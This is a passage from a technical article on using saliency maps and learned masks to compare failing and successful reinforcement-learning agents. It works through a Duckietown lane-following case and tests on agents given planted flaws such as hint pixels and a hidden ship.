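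SARFA is particularly useful for agents such as DQN, whose outputs combine how good the situation is with how good each action is. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five techniques on four DQN agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. None of the SARFA maps they inspected highlighted the score display, while all the other techniques regularly did. If the score display is bright in a failing DQN agent's blur map but dark in its SARFA map, it probably affects the agent's estimate of how the game is going more than its choice of action.

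### Learned masks

The mask that Shi and colleagues used for the stuck car comes from a network called SSINet. For each frame s, it outputs a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and training minimises

L = Σ ½‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m‖<sub>1</sub>,

where the sum runs over a batch of frames. The first term is small when the policy acts on the masked frame as it did on the original. The second adds up the mask's values and multiplies the total by α, so keeping more of the image costs more. Shi and colleagues collected 50,000 frames with the policy's action on each, reused the policy's own early layers as the first half of the mask network, and trained only the second half.

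The choice of α strongly affects which features appear in the mask. As Shi and colleagues raised α, the mask shrank to the inner sides of the lane markings and the nearest stretch of road. They treat this as a way to rank features by importance, since the features that remain at a high α are the ones the policy needs most. But a lake may also appear in one policy's mask and not in another's only because the two masks were computed with different values of α.

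Masks and blur maps can disagree, and both can miss a feature. Suppose a policy steers left whenever it detects either the edge line or the lake. Blurring only one doesn't change the action, because the other is still visible, so both are dark in the blur map. A mask has to keep one of them to reproduce the action, and it will tend to keep the edge line because the lake takes up more pixels. The lake then appears in neither map, although the policy would steer by it if the line disappeared. Zuo and colleagues make the related criticism that perturbing one local feature at a time ignores the joint effect of several.

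SSINet hides pixels by multiplying them by zero, which turns them black. This can't hide anything that is already black. In the Atari game Tennis the relevant features were black, so Shi and colleagues had to add a small value to every pixel first.

VisionMask instead replaces hidden pixels with a chosen fill. Zuo and colleagues tested four fills in Super Mario Bros with an insertion test. The test starts from a fully hidden image, restores the pixels in order of saliency, and measures how quickly the probability of the original action recovers. The score was 67.5 with a fill matching the game's background, 56.9 with a blur, 54.5 with the average colour and 51.7 with black.

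*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues against matching actions at all. Its masks preserved the policy's reward while the actions varied, so matching actions does not fully capture a policy's goals. That seems right for understanding a good policy. But explaining why a car got stuck requires explaining its action, and a mask that preserves reward could leave out the feature behind a bad action.

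### Four imaginary policies

When comparing two maps, reporting only the lake's brightness or only its share of the total brightness can mislead, as a simple invented example shows.

Suppose a policy's logit for steering left is the sum of two weights, one that counts if the lane line is visible and another that counts if the lake is visible. Both are in view. Hiding a feature removes its weight from the logit, so its perturbation saliency is half the square of the weight. The lake is the only background. Take four policies:

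| Weights (line, lake) | Line saliency | Lake saliency | Background share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.2) | 2 | 0.02 | 1% |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| (4, 0.4) | 8 | 0.08 | 1% |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.125 | 0.02 | 14% |

The reference policy has weights (2, 0.2). The policy with weights (2, 1) is the clear case. It responds to the line as strongly as the reference does but much more strongly to the lake, so the lake's raw saliency and its share both increase.

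The policy with weights (4, 0.4) has four times the reference's lake saliency, but only because all its logits are twice as large. The lake is no more important to it relative to the line, so the share is unchanged. Someone who compared only raw values would suspect the lake for no good reason.

With weights (0.5, 0.2), the lake's share rises from 1% to 14% because the policy uses the lane line less. Its response to the lake is exactly the same as the reference's. Someone who looked only at shares would conclude that the policy had learned to use the lake, when its problem is that it barely uses the line. The investigator should therefore report both the raw values and the shares.

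Lake saliency and background share together aren't enough to determine whether the lake changes what the car does. Suppose the logit for going straight is always 0.6 and the car takes the action with the higher logit. If we hide the lake, the policy with weights (2, 1) still steers left, because its logit for steering left is 2, which is above 0.6. The policy with weights (0.5, 0.2) switches to going straight, because its logit for steering left falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The second policy has lower lake saliency and a lower background share, but hiding the lake changes its action because its two logits were only 0.1 apart.

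Different techniques also give different shares for the same policy. For the policy with weights (2, 1), the lake's share is 20% under perturbation saliency, which squares the weights, and 33% under gradient saliency, which doesn't. SARFA gives 27% if the only alternative action has a logit of zero. All three calculations are correct, so it makes no sense to compare one policy's gradient map with another policy's blur map.

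### Measuring the difference

The four-policy example has only two features, but a real map has thousands of pixels. The most common summary is the correlation between the two maps:

r = cov(P, Q) / (σ<sub>P</sub> σ<sub>Q</sub>),

where P and Q are the maps, cov is their covariance, and σ is the standard deviation of each map's values. This is the measure behind the 0.924 that Guo and colleagues found between seeds. Correlation ignores the overall size of the values, so policies with weights (2, 0.2) and (4, 0.4) have perfectly correlated maps. It also treats an extra bright region and a missing one alike, so a low correlation says that two maps differ but not which policy uses more of what.

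The KL divergence does distinguish the two cases. First, rescale each map so that its values add up to 1. If F is the failing policy's map and R is the reference's, then

D(F‖R) = Σ<sub>i</sub> F<sub>i</sub> ln(F<sub>i</sub>/R<sub>i</sub>).

D(F‖R) is large when the failing policy's map is bright where the reference's map is dark, as when the failing policy relies on a spurious feature. Swapping the maps gives D(R‖F), which is large in the opposite case, as when the failing policy misses a feature that the reference uses. If the failing policy has weights (2, 1) and the reference has (2, 0.2), D(F‖R) is 0.43 and D(R‖F) is 0.18.

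Guo and colleagues compared agents to human gaze in only one direction, because they wanted to penalise an agent only for missing what people looked at. People can keep an object in mind without looking at it, so a region they don't look at may still be relevant. This reason doesn't apply when comparing two policies, so an investigator should compute both directions.

The formula is undefined where the map in the denominator is exactly zero. Guo and colleagues add a tiny constant, about 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, to prevent this. But if 1% of the failing policy's saliency falls where the reference's map is zero, that adds about 0.3 to D(F‖R), nearly as much as the total difference in the example above. A larger constant would reduce this effect, and the constant has to be the same in every comparison.

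Measuring the share of saliency on whole objects is often clearer. Beylier and colleagues label the objects in 50 frames, find how much of the saliency falls on each object, and average over the frames. This turns an agent's maps into a short list of numbers, and the distance between two agents is the straight-line distance between their lists. They use the ANOSIM test to check whether agents in the same group are closer to each other than to agents in other groups. Its result, R, is 0 when the groups don't separate and 1 when they separate completely.

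With ten agents for each of four algorithms, R was between 0.80 and 0.93 in the four Atari games. The p-value was 0.01 every time, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings. An investigator could run the same test with several failing seeds as one group and several successful seeds as the other.

Object shares depend on the labels, however. Beylier and colleagues deliberately introduced labelling errors in a driving task. With a few large objects, deleting one from the labels changed the result a lot. With many tiny objects, swapping their labels did more damage.

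The background share is the part of the saliency that falls outside every labelled object. Its absolute level means little as a measure of how much a policy uses irrelevant features. In Beylier and colleagues' versions of Pong, gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and perturbation saliency all put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, on average across the trained agents. Their preferred technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides each neuron's contribution among the neurons that feed into it, put most of the saliency on the objects. The background fills most of Pong's screen, so even faint saliency spread across it adds up. A background share of 60% in a failing policy is therefore unremarkable unless the reference policy's share, under the same technique, is much lower.

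For scenes in which someone has marked the relevant features by hand, Shi and colleagues define two rates. The feature overlapping rate (FOR) is the fraction of the relevant area that the mask keeps, and the background elimination rate (BER) is the fraction of the background that it removes:

FOR = |kept ∩ relevant| / |relevant|

BER = 1 − |kept ∩ background| / |background|.

Each rate is easy to maximise alone. A mask that keeps the whole image has a FOR of 100% and a BER of 0%, and an empty mask has a FOR of 0% and a BER of 100%.

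Suppose a 120-by-160 frame has 1,000 pixels of lane markings and 18,200 pixels of background, and a mask keeps 800 of the lane-marking pixels and 910 of the background pixels. Its FOR is 80% and its BER is 95%, but more than half of the pixels it keeps are background. Because the background is so large, a small drop in BER can mean a big change in what the mask shows. Here, keeping another 910 background pixels would reduce BER by only five percentage points.

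Both rates also depend on the cut-off for counting a pixel as kept and on the annotator's judgement. For their driving tasks, Shi and colleagues marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line as the relevant features, partly because human drivers use them. A policy that steers well by another reliable feature, such as the far kerb, would get a poor FOR.

### Differences that come from the technique

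Maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the features the policies use. Altering a frame can produce an image that neither policy has encountered, and Zuo and colleagues note that such images may not be physically meaningful. The two policies may also differ in how strongly they react to unfamiliar images. If the failing policy reacts more strongly, its blur map will be brighter almost everywhere, including on the lake. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes saliency maps as experiments on pixels. These experiments alter the image without changing the underlying state of the game.

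A map's score also depends on how pixels are altered. Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests on 1,000 states from each game, hiding pixels with either black or random values. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps made by covering patches with black squares scored 3.08 on the black version of the test, compared with 0.53 for random maps. On the random-pixel version, the same maps scored 0.54, compared with 0.85 for random maps. Maps made with grey squares showed the reverse pattern. Blur maps also did poorly on the black version, although blurring is supposed to avoid this dependence. Huber and colleagues concluded that each map shows sensitivity to one particular kind of change, and that no technique was best in all situations.

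*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly concludes that, for neural networks in general, a feature that is relevant under one baseline value can be irrelevant under another. Four years after Huber and colleagues' benchmark, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still repeats the suggestion that researchers should first work out which kind of perturbation suits the task. For the stuck car, covering the lake with grass is more sensible than covering it with black, because the car has driven past grass.

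Saliency maps can also highlight the wrong place. Some techniques compute a coarse map deep inside the network and stretch it to the size of the image. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) shows that this shifts the highlights. For example, if a network layer reads an 84-pixel-wide image through 8-pixel-wide windows that start every 4 pixels, there are 20 windows, and the last starts at pixel 76. Stretching 20 values over 84 pixels makes each 4.2 pixels wide, so the last value starts at pixel 79.8, nearly 4 pixels too far right. That is enough to move a highlight from a thin edge line onto the grass beside it. Pham and Cangelosi's solution is a network whose first windows don't overlap, but the agent has to be trained with it from the start, so it can't be used on an existing policy.

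Imprecise maps have a similar problem even without stretching. In Beylier and colleagues' Pong experiments, the displayed score was brighter under gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation saliency than under layer-wise relevance propagation. They suspect that when the paddle moves close to the top wall, some of its saliency ends up on the score above. If a failing policy spends more time near that wall, its scoreboard would look brighter only because of where its paddle is. Using the same frames for both policies prevents this.

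Different techniques can also highlight different things for the same policy. Zuo and colleagues report that Greydanus-style and SARFA maps often highlight irrelevant objects or background where VisionMask highlights an enemy or the car ahead. They tested the maps by using each one as a mask and checking how often the agent still chose its original action. In Super Mario Bros, it did so 17% of the time with either Greydanus-style or SARFA maps and 96% of the time with VisionMask. The gap was much smaller in a highway simulator, where the rates were 93% for Greydanus-style maps and 98% for both SARFA and VisionMask.

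This comparison favours VisionMask, because its masks are trained to reproduce the agent's action and the other maps aren't. Some of the agents may also have really responded to the background, in which case the sharper, more sensible-looking map would be less accurate. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to conclude from a bright background in a single blur map that the policy relies on the background.

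### Randomising the weights

A map that explains what a policy has learned should change when we destroy what the policy has learned. Adebayo and colleagues call tests of this sanity checks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes passing them as a necessary condition for any explanation technique. In one check, the researcher replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputes the map each time. In the textbook's example from image classification, multiplying the gradient by the input leaves the outline of a bird visible throughout, so much of that map comes from the picture rather than from the network. In another check, the researcher trains a network on random labels, and the map shouldn't then highlight the features that distinguish the real classes.

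Huber and colleagues applied the layer-by-layer check to their Atari agents. Most of the techniques passed, but the Greydanus-style maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. Replacing the blur with black made little difference. Measuring the change for the chosen action alone, rather than for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. Huber and colleagues think this is because the original formula picks up a general disturbance in the outputs rather than a specific change in the decision.

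This weakness is especially bad for a policy contrast, because two checkpoints of one agent may detect the same things in the image and differ mainly in how the output layer uses them. For instance, both may detect the lake while only one steers by it. A technique that barely depends on the output layer would produce similar maps for both and hide the difference the investigator is looking for. Blur maps for a policy contrast should therefore score a single action, the same one for both policies.

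LIME, another of the five techniques, had a different problem because it divides the image into segments and scores each segment as a whole. The segments depend only on the image, so the edges in its maps stayed in the same places whatever the weights were, and the maps were nearly unchanged by a similarity measure based on edges. Any two policies would have similar LIME maps by that measure. A network with random weights is therefore a useful addition to the seed baseline. If its map correlates with the reference's at 0.8, for example, then a correlation of 0.9 between the failing policy and the reference is much weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

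Passing these checks shows that a map depends on the network but not that it is correct, and researchers usually have no known answer to compare it with. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) are trying to provide one in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that gradients can pass through, and its memory and screen match a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can then compare a gradient map with the console's known workings, and a first demonstration did this for the path from joystick to screen. So far, the comparison covers only the console's mechanism, not a trained policy's, so it can show whether a technique works on a complicated program but not whether a particular agent's map is correct.

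### Settings for a fair comparison

Both policies need the same settings, including the size and spacing of the blurred patches, the fill colour, the action under explanation, the value of α and the cut-off for masks. The maps also need a common colour scale, because software often rescales each map to its own brightest point, which would make the maps of the policies with weights (2, 0.2) and (4, 0.4) look identical. A learned mask can vary with the random seed used in training, so it is worth training several for each policy to measure how much they differ.

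The investigator should also use more than one technique, preferably ones that work differently. Agreement between a blur map and a learned mask is more convincing than agreement between blurring patches and covering them with grey, which are very similar methods. Beylier and colleagues repeated their Breakout analysis with four techniques, and DQN and QR-DQN agents favoured the bricks in all of them. The absolute numbers differed, though, and SmoothGrad exaggerated the importance of the bricks for the PPO and A2C agents, which would have made the contrast between the algorithms look smaller.

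Another of their experiments, in which a simulated arm had to press the button matching a colour on a display, gave less clear results. They compared agents trained with moving buttons with agents trained with fixed ones. Layer-wise relevance propagation put significantly more saliency on the buttons for the agents trained with moving ones (p = 0.009, ten agents per group). Gradient saliency differed in the same direction, but not significantly at the 0.01 level.

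Two techniques may disagree about whether the lake is brighter in the failing policy's map only because they were set up differently or run with too few samples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which the rankings from techniques that people treat as interchangeable had median correlations below 0.5. The paper recommends first checking that both techniques explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing their baselines, and then rerunning each with more samples to measure how much of the gap is approximation error. If the techniques still disagree about the lake after these checks, the maps alone can't show whether the failing policy uses it more than the reference does.

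## Lane-following agents that attend to the background, worked through

The 2020 Duckietown study by Shi and colleagues, the source of the stuck-car example, is the closest published case of comparing explanations of failing and successful agents. Shi and colleagues explained an agent that failed in new scenes, compared three training algorithms on the same roads, and tried to connect the explanations to return. Later work casts doubt on parts of their reasoning, and most of these doubts apply to any comparison of this kind.

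### A bend outside the training map

The car receives a 120-by-160 colour image from a single camera and outputs two numbers, one for speed and one for steering. It earns reward for driving fast and keeping to the right-hand side of the road, and loses reward for hitting obstacles or driving onto the grass.

Shi and colleagues trained their agents on one simple map and tested them on ten. In their published code, *SSINet*, the training map is an empty loop of road. The other maps add corners, U-turns, S-turns or a zigzag, and each of the five layouts comes in two versions.

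At the left-hand bend beside the grass and the lake, the agent's learned mask shifted from the edge line to the background, and the car got stuck. Shi and colleagues call this "attention shift" and use it to explain why agents fail in scenes they haven't trained on.

Another possibility is that the mask ended up on the lake because the mask network failed. In the code's example commands, the mask network also trains only on the empty loop, so the scene at the bend was unlike any in either network's training. The policy clearly failed there, since the car got stuck, and the mask network may have failed for the same reason.

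Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that a network that learns what to mask has to generalise to new scenes just as the policy does, and nobody knows in advance whether it will. Their example is Dodgeball, a game in which the player avoids walls, enemies and thrown balls. On a training level, an agent with a learned mask used mainly the area around the player and some of the level's structure. On a new level, it still used the area around the player, but the rest of what it used made no apparent sense.

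Their masks were part of the agent and trained with it, whereas Shi and colleagues added theirs afterwards. Shi and colleagues' mask network reuses the policy's early layers, so if those layers respond strongly to the lake, the mask may reflect something real about the policy. But the second half of the mask network is separate and can introduce errors of its own.

A simple check is to feed the policy the masked frames from the bend and see whether it still chooses the same actions. If it doesn't, the mask does not explain those actions. The mask could still be wrong even if the actions match. For example, if the stuck car outputs nearly the same command whatever is in view, almost any mask will reproduce its action, and the lake may be in the mask without affecting that action.

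Retraining the mask network on frames from the new map would help, because the penalty on visible pixels would then train it to hide anything the policy doesn't need there. A blur map would also help. It has other faults, but it isn't trained, so it can't fail to generalise in this way.

A learned mask can also carry information through its shape. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a mask network trained together with the network that reads the masked input can signal the right answer by leaving one particular feature visible, even if that feature's value is irrelevant. Shi and colleagues' policy was frozen, so it couldn't learn such a code. Still, the border between a strip of grass and a blacked-out area is an edge, and a policy that steers by edges might respond to it. This is speculative, but it is another reason to check a mask against a different technique.

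### Why did PPO drive better?

Shi and colleagues also trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 and compared them with PPO in the same scenes. PPO had the highest return on every map. The masks for SAC and TD3 kept nearly all of the relevant features but also much of the background. The code's documentation presents this comparison as a way to explain "why the agent performs well or badly", which suggests that SAC and TD3 drove worse because they responded to the background.

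This may be true, but the three algorithms differ in many other ways. All three train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates future reward. PPO's critic estimates how good a situation is, and PPO learns only from recent driving. In SAC and TD3, the critic estimates how good each action is, the actor learns to choose actions with high estimates, and both networks learn from a large store of older experience. Each algorithm also needs its own tuning. The code's example commands use batch sizes of 4 for PPO, 128 for SAC and 32 for TD3.

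The example command for TD3 trains the agent on a different map, one with corners. The settings in these commands don't fully match those in the paper, so the published comparison may have used the same map for all three. If it didn't, the difference in training maps could also account for the results.

Whether the actor and critic share layers can also affect what a policy learns from its training scenes. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared image-processing layers with agents whose actor and critic had separate ones. With separate layers, the actor's representation held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while the critic's held 35% more. They also proved that the gap between training and test return has an upper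 limit that grows with the square root of this information in the actor's representation.

PPO agents often share these layers between the actor and critic, while Shi and colleagues' SAC agent kept them separate. Garcin and colleagues' findings suggest that separate layers should have made the SAC policy less dependent on the scenery of its training map, so this difference probably doesn't explain why SAC did worse. But they studied only algorithms that learn from recent experience, which excludes SAC and TD3. Other versions of SAC also connect the two networks differently. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019), the actor and critic share layers that the actor's learning signal can't change. Shi and colleagues' result may therefore apply only to one way of building SAC.

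The comparison also covers only three algorithms, so even if mask quality had nothing to do with return, the algorithm with the best return would have the best masks one time in three. PPO's lead on all ten maps shows that it drove better, but adds little evidence about why.

The same study also trained PPO agents with five network designs. Two of these, RefineNet-1 and RefineNet-2, differed only in the standard image network at their base. Comparing them would leave far fewer possible explanations for a difference in return than comparing PPO with TD3.

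Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, controlled for much more. They compared driving agents with the same network design, training data, algorithm (SAC) and starting seed, which differed only in their rewards. One agent earned reward for progress along its route. Another had the same rewards plus a penalty for coming close to a collision and terms for comfort and speed. They examined the network's attention weights instead of computing saliency maps. These weights are numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to the network's summary of the scene.

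The first agent gave 33.5% of its attention to the planned route and the second gave it 16.4%. On the 50 drives used to measure attention, the first agent never crashed or left the road and the second did so in eight, but their accuracy on the full test set was almost the same, at 97.26% and 97.44%. The share of attention on a feature can therefore differ by a factor of two between agents with little difference in overall performance. The extra background in the SAC and TD3 masks might similarly have had little to do with their lower returns.

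### What the correlations with return can show

To support their claim, Shi and colleagues measured how well return tracks FOR (the share of the relevant features that a mask keeps) and BER (the share of the background that it removes). Each rate alone had a weak or moderate relationship with return, but their product had a much stronger one, with R² values from 0.50 to 0.76. R² is the share of the variation in return that a straight-line fit accounts for, so these values correspond to correlations of about 0.71 to 0.87.

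Multiplying the rates makes sense because a mask then can't score well by maximising only one. For example, a mask with a FOR of 98% and a BER of 60% scores 0.59, while one with a FOR of 85% and a BER of 95% scores 0.81. Masks like those for SAC and TD3 would score well on FOR but much worse on the product.

But these figures come from different masks of one agent, whose weights stayed the same. For this agent, masks that fit the hand-marked features better went with higher returns, which is some evidence that the masks pick out something important to it. The analysis can't show whether differences between agents' masks account for differences in their returns, because that would take a correlation across many agents, which the three-algorithm comparison needs.

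A relationship that holds for one agent can reverse for another. In one drive that Benabdelouahad and colleagues studied, attention to other road users rose with collision risk for the agent with the collision penalty (correlation 0.61) but fell for the agent without it (−0.39).

Pooling agents without distinguishing them can also hide a relationship. For the agent with the penalty, the same correlation averaged 0.29 within drives where risk varied a lot, but only 0.09 across all moments pooled from the 50 drives. Drives differ in their usual levels of risk and attention, and these differences obscured the relationship. A study of many lane-following agents would similarly need to separate variation within each agent from variation between agents.

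### Driving with the background hidden

The best evidence for Shi and colleagues' claim comes from a different test. They hid the regions outside the mask and let the same agent drive, and its return rose on nine of the ten maps. The agent's weights, algorithm and training history were the same in both conditions, so differences between PPO, SAC and TD3 can't explain the improvement. This test is close to an intervention, which means deliberately changing one feature to see how it affects behaviour.

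If masking were as likely to lower return as to raise it, at least nine improvements out of ten would occur by chance about 1% of the time. That figure assumes the maps are independent, but they aren't fully independent because they come in five pairs and the same mask network processed all of them. The result is still impressive, because blacking out parts of an image produces frames unlike those the policy trained on, which should normally make driving worse.

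Learned masks don't always help. Horsch and colleagues added one to an agent and tested it on unseen levels of ten games. Average return rose in four games, mostly by small amounts, and fell in six. They trained the mask together with the policy, so the policy could adapt to it during training.

The agent's return rose when it drove with the masks. Identical actions would have produced the same return, so the masks changed the agent's actions, which means the original policy was responding to something in the regions they hid. On these maps, the masks therefore did not capture everything the policy used, although they were good at removing what harmed it.

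This is probably because the mask network learned from the training map which regions to keep and continued to hide everything else in new scenes, while the policy reacted to some of the new scenery. If so, the policy did respond to irrelevant background, as Shi and colleagues say, but some of that background was dark in the mask rather than bright.

The test also can't show that the lake caused the failure at the bend. The mask there kept the background and hid the edge line, so the lake would still have been visible in the masked frames. Because masking hides many things at once, it also doesn't identify which of them hurt performance. A useful control would be to hide a random region of the same size, or to use the mask from a different frame. If return rose just as much, the agent would simply be benefiting from a less cluttered image.

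### Should a mask preserve actions or rewards?

Three years later, Yang, Wang and colleagues from the same department at Tsinghua University, including Shi, argued for masks that preserve reward instead of actions in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. They reason that agents learn to collect reward and that actions are only a means to it.

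In the first of their two examples, a car can avoid an oncoming vehicle by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15. Both actions earn the same reward, but a mask that has to reproduce the exact number may keep features that matter only for the difference between 0.12 and 0.15.

In the other example, a ball game, two agents move right in the same situation. One is trying to catch the middle ball and the other to avoid the left one. Yang and colleagues say that matching actions would highlight the same features for both agents, because both move right.

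The first example is good, but the second seems mistaken. A mask has to preserve the policy's action when the policy is given the masked image, so it depends on how the policy responds when parts of the image are missing. If hiding the middle ball stops the catching agent from moving right but has no effect on the avoiding agent, their masks should differ. Matching actions would give the same mask only if the two networks responded the same way to every masked version of the image.

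Their method is called RL-in-RL, because it uses reinforcement learning to explain a reinforcement learning agent. For a frame s, a network produces a mask m, and the frozen policy π chooses one action on the original frame and another on the masked frame. The environment gives a reward R for each action, and the mask network's own reward is

r̃ = −[R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(m ⊙ s))]².

This is highest, at zero, when the two actions earn the same reward. As in the earlier method, a penalty of α‖m‖<sub>1</sub> discourages masks that keep everything. They trained the mask network with PPO because ordinary gradient training requires knowing how the reward would change with a slightly different action, which the environment doesn't provide. Each episode lasts one step before resetting, so both actions start from the same state. A longer version compares the rewards over several steps. With ten steps,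 the masks highlighted the same lines as before, but further ahead.

*MaDi* (2023) avoids the gradient problem differently, by training its masks to reduce the critic's error. If a mask hides something the critic needs to estimate future reward, the error rises, so the mask network learns to leave it visible. The masks are meant to hide distractions during training rather than to explain a finished policy.

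In Duckietown, the action-matching masks highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line. The reward-matching masks highlighted only the right line, except when the left line was the only one in view. To find out which lines mattered, Yang and colleagues removed them from the road and measured the policy's return, averaged over 100 random seeds. Removing the yellow line made almost no difference, removing the left line reduced return slightly, and removing the right line reduced it sharply.

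This also affects Shi and colleagues' FOR, which counts the centre line as a relevant feature. A PPO agent that ignored the line would have a lower FOR, even though Yang and colleagues' agent drove about as well without it.

They then trained a policy on roads with no yellow line, and its action-matching mask still highlighted the line when one appeared. They conclude that the mask must be wrong because the policy had learned without the line. This doesn't follow, because a policy may well react to an object it never encountered in training, as seems to happen with the lake. Changing the line and checking whether the policy's actions change would show whether the mask is wrong.

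Their next experiment is more convincing. They kept the same reinforcement learning method but rewarded the mask network for reproducing actions instead of rewards, and the yellow line reappeared in the masks. The difference therefore came from the objective, not the training method. Actions on masked frames also matched the original actions less closely when they removed the yellow line and more closely when they added two extra lines. They suggest that the line helps the policy work out its exact position, and they call these masks overfitted because the masks preserve details that don't affect reward.

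If they are right about the yellow line's role, the policy relies on the line in the sense used here, since changing the line changes the policy's actions, but it doesn't need the line to drive well. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates explanations of an agent's behaviour, of the outcomes of that behaviour, and of predictions about those outcomes. In these terms, the yellow line helps explain the policy's behaviour but not its outcome. Action-matching and reward-matching masks can therefore both be correct, because they explain different things.

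Where both kinds of mask work well, they retain about as much useful information. Yang and colleagues let agents play three Atari games on masked frames alone and averaged the returns over five seeds:

| Game | Reward-matching mask | Action-matching mask | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

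The gap between the two learned masks is small. The blur and gradient maps did much worse, but those techniques weren't designed to produce images an agent can play from.

Reward matching also has weaknesses as a way to diagnose failures. Once the car is stuck, many of its possible actions may earn roughly the same reward. The reward term then does little to keep any pixels visible, and the penalty on visible pixels pushes the mask towards being empty. Games with rare rewards have a similar problem. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps brought any reward, so on most frames the one-step version has almost nothing to match. Yang and colleagues' masks for Pong still looked sensible, perhaps because the network generalised from the few informative frames. The multi-step version should reduce the problem.

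Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) had already tried a compromise in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that most techniques explain single actions rather than long-term behaviour, and they trained masks to preserve a whole sequence of actions and the critic's estimates of future reward. They call the features that the masks keep "causal", following the economist Clive Granger, for whom a cause is something that helps to predict its effect. A lake that helps to predict a policy's actions would count as causal in this sense, whether or not it contributes to the car's failure.

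An action-matching mask is a sensible first step for the stuck car, and Yang and colleagues agree that such masks help people predict what an agent will do. A reward-matching mask for the successful policy can then show which features it needs to keep earning reward. If the successful policy's mask includes the edge line and the failing policy's mask includes the lake, both features are worth testing.

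Attention shift persisted when the objective changed from matching actions to matching rewards. At a zigzag turn that Yang and colleagues' agent had not encountered in training, the reward-matching mask drifted onto the grass, much as Shi and colleagues' mask had drifted onto the lake. This makes action matching a less likely cause of the drift. But the new mask network, like the earlier one, reused the policy's early layers and had to deal with an unfamiliar scene. The second case therefore doesn't show whether the policy was responding to the grass or the mask network was failing to explain the policy.

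## Trying the comparison on agents with a known flaw

Nobody knew what the policy relied on, so nobody could check whether the masks that shifted onto the lake and the grass were right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in an agent and checking whether the explanations reveal it. If a method misses a planted flaw, researchers have little reason to trust it on an agent whose flaws are unknown.

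Planting a flaw also lets researchers count two kinds of error. Without a planted flaw, a lake that is bright in a failing car's map seems to explain the failure even if it did no harm, and a spurious feature that stays dark goes unnoticed.

But an agent trained with a useless cue on the screen may learn to ignore it, and then a map that leaves the cue dark is correct. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked for this in tests on image classifiers. After training a classifier on images with a planted cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it. They called the classifier spurious only if this moved more than 85% of the images into the class associated with the cue. A normal classifier had to stay below 10% for every cue they tested.

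### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues planted a flaw in Atari agents. They encoded a strong expert agent's most likely action in every frame, using light and dark pixels at the top of the screen. Some agents learned to copy the expert from frames with these hints. Control agents learned from frames with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. Comparing a hinted agent with a control agent is close to the best kind of comparison, in which the two policies' training differs in only one cue.

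Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at least as well as human players. Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell the overfit agents from the control agents by watching them play. But the saliency maps, made by blurring one small patch at a time, differed clearly between the two groups in all three games.

They then showed 31 students videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them. The number who named the control agent as more robust rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%), while the number who named the overfit agent fell from 15 (48.4%) to 8 (25.8%). Five students were undecided each time.

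Before seeing the maps, 21 students thought that the overfit agent mainly used the ball. Afterwards, 21 thought that it mainly used the hint pixels. So at least three students noticed the hint pixels without concluding that the control agent was more robust. The maps helped students more with identifying what the agent used than with recognising it as a problem.

Some of the improvement may also have come from watching the agents a second time. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much.

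This test was easy for the technique because blurring easily destroys the information in a few isolated bright pixels. The hints also stayed in one place and gave the right answer in every frame. The clouds in Sonic the Hedgehog are probably harder to find in a map because they are spread across the screen and indicate progress only indirectly.

### An agent that couldn't see its own ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) planted the opposite kind of flaw by removing something the agent should use. In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens. The researchers trained one of their two agents with the ship masked out, so it never saw its own position.

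Finding a suitable flaw took several attempts. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, which anyone could spot. An agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were anyway, and an agent that couldn't see the aliens never learned to play well. An agent that couldn't see its own ship needed 160 million steps of training, compared with 50 million frames for the normal agent, but it reached almost the same average score, and people couldn't identify it by watching.

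Olson and colleagues used counterfactual states instead of saliency maps. These are altered frames meant to make the agent choose a different action. One network compresses the frame and discards whatever indicates the agent's action. Another redraws the frame from this compressed version and a new set of action probabilities. Ideally, only the things that matter to the agent's choice change. The ship never moved in the altered frames for the flawed agent.

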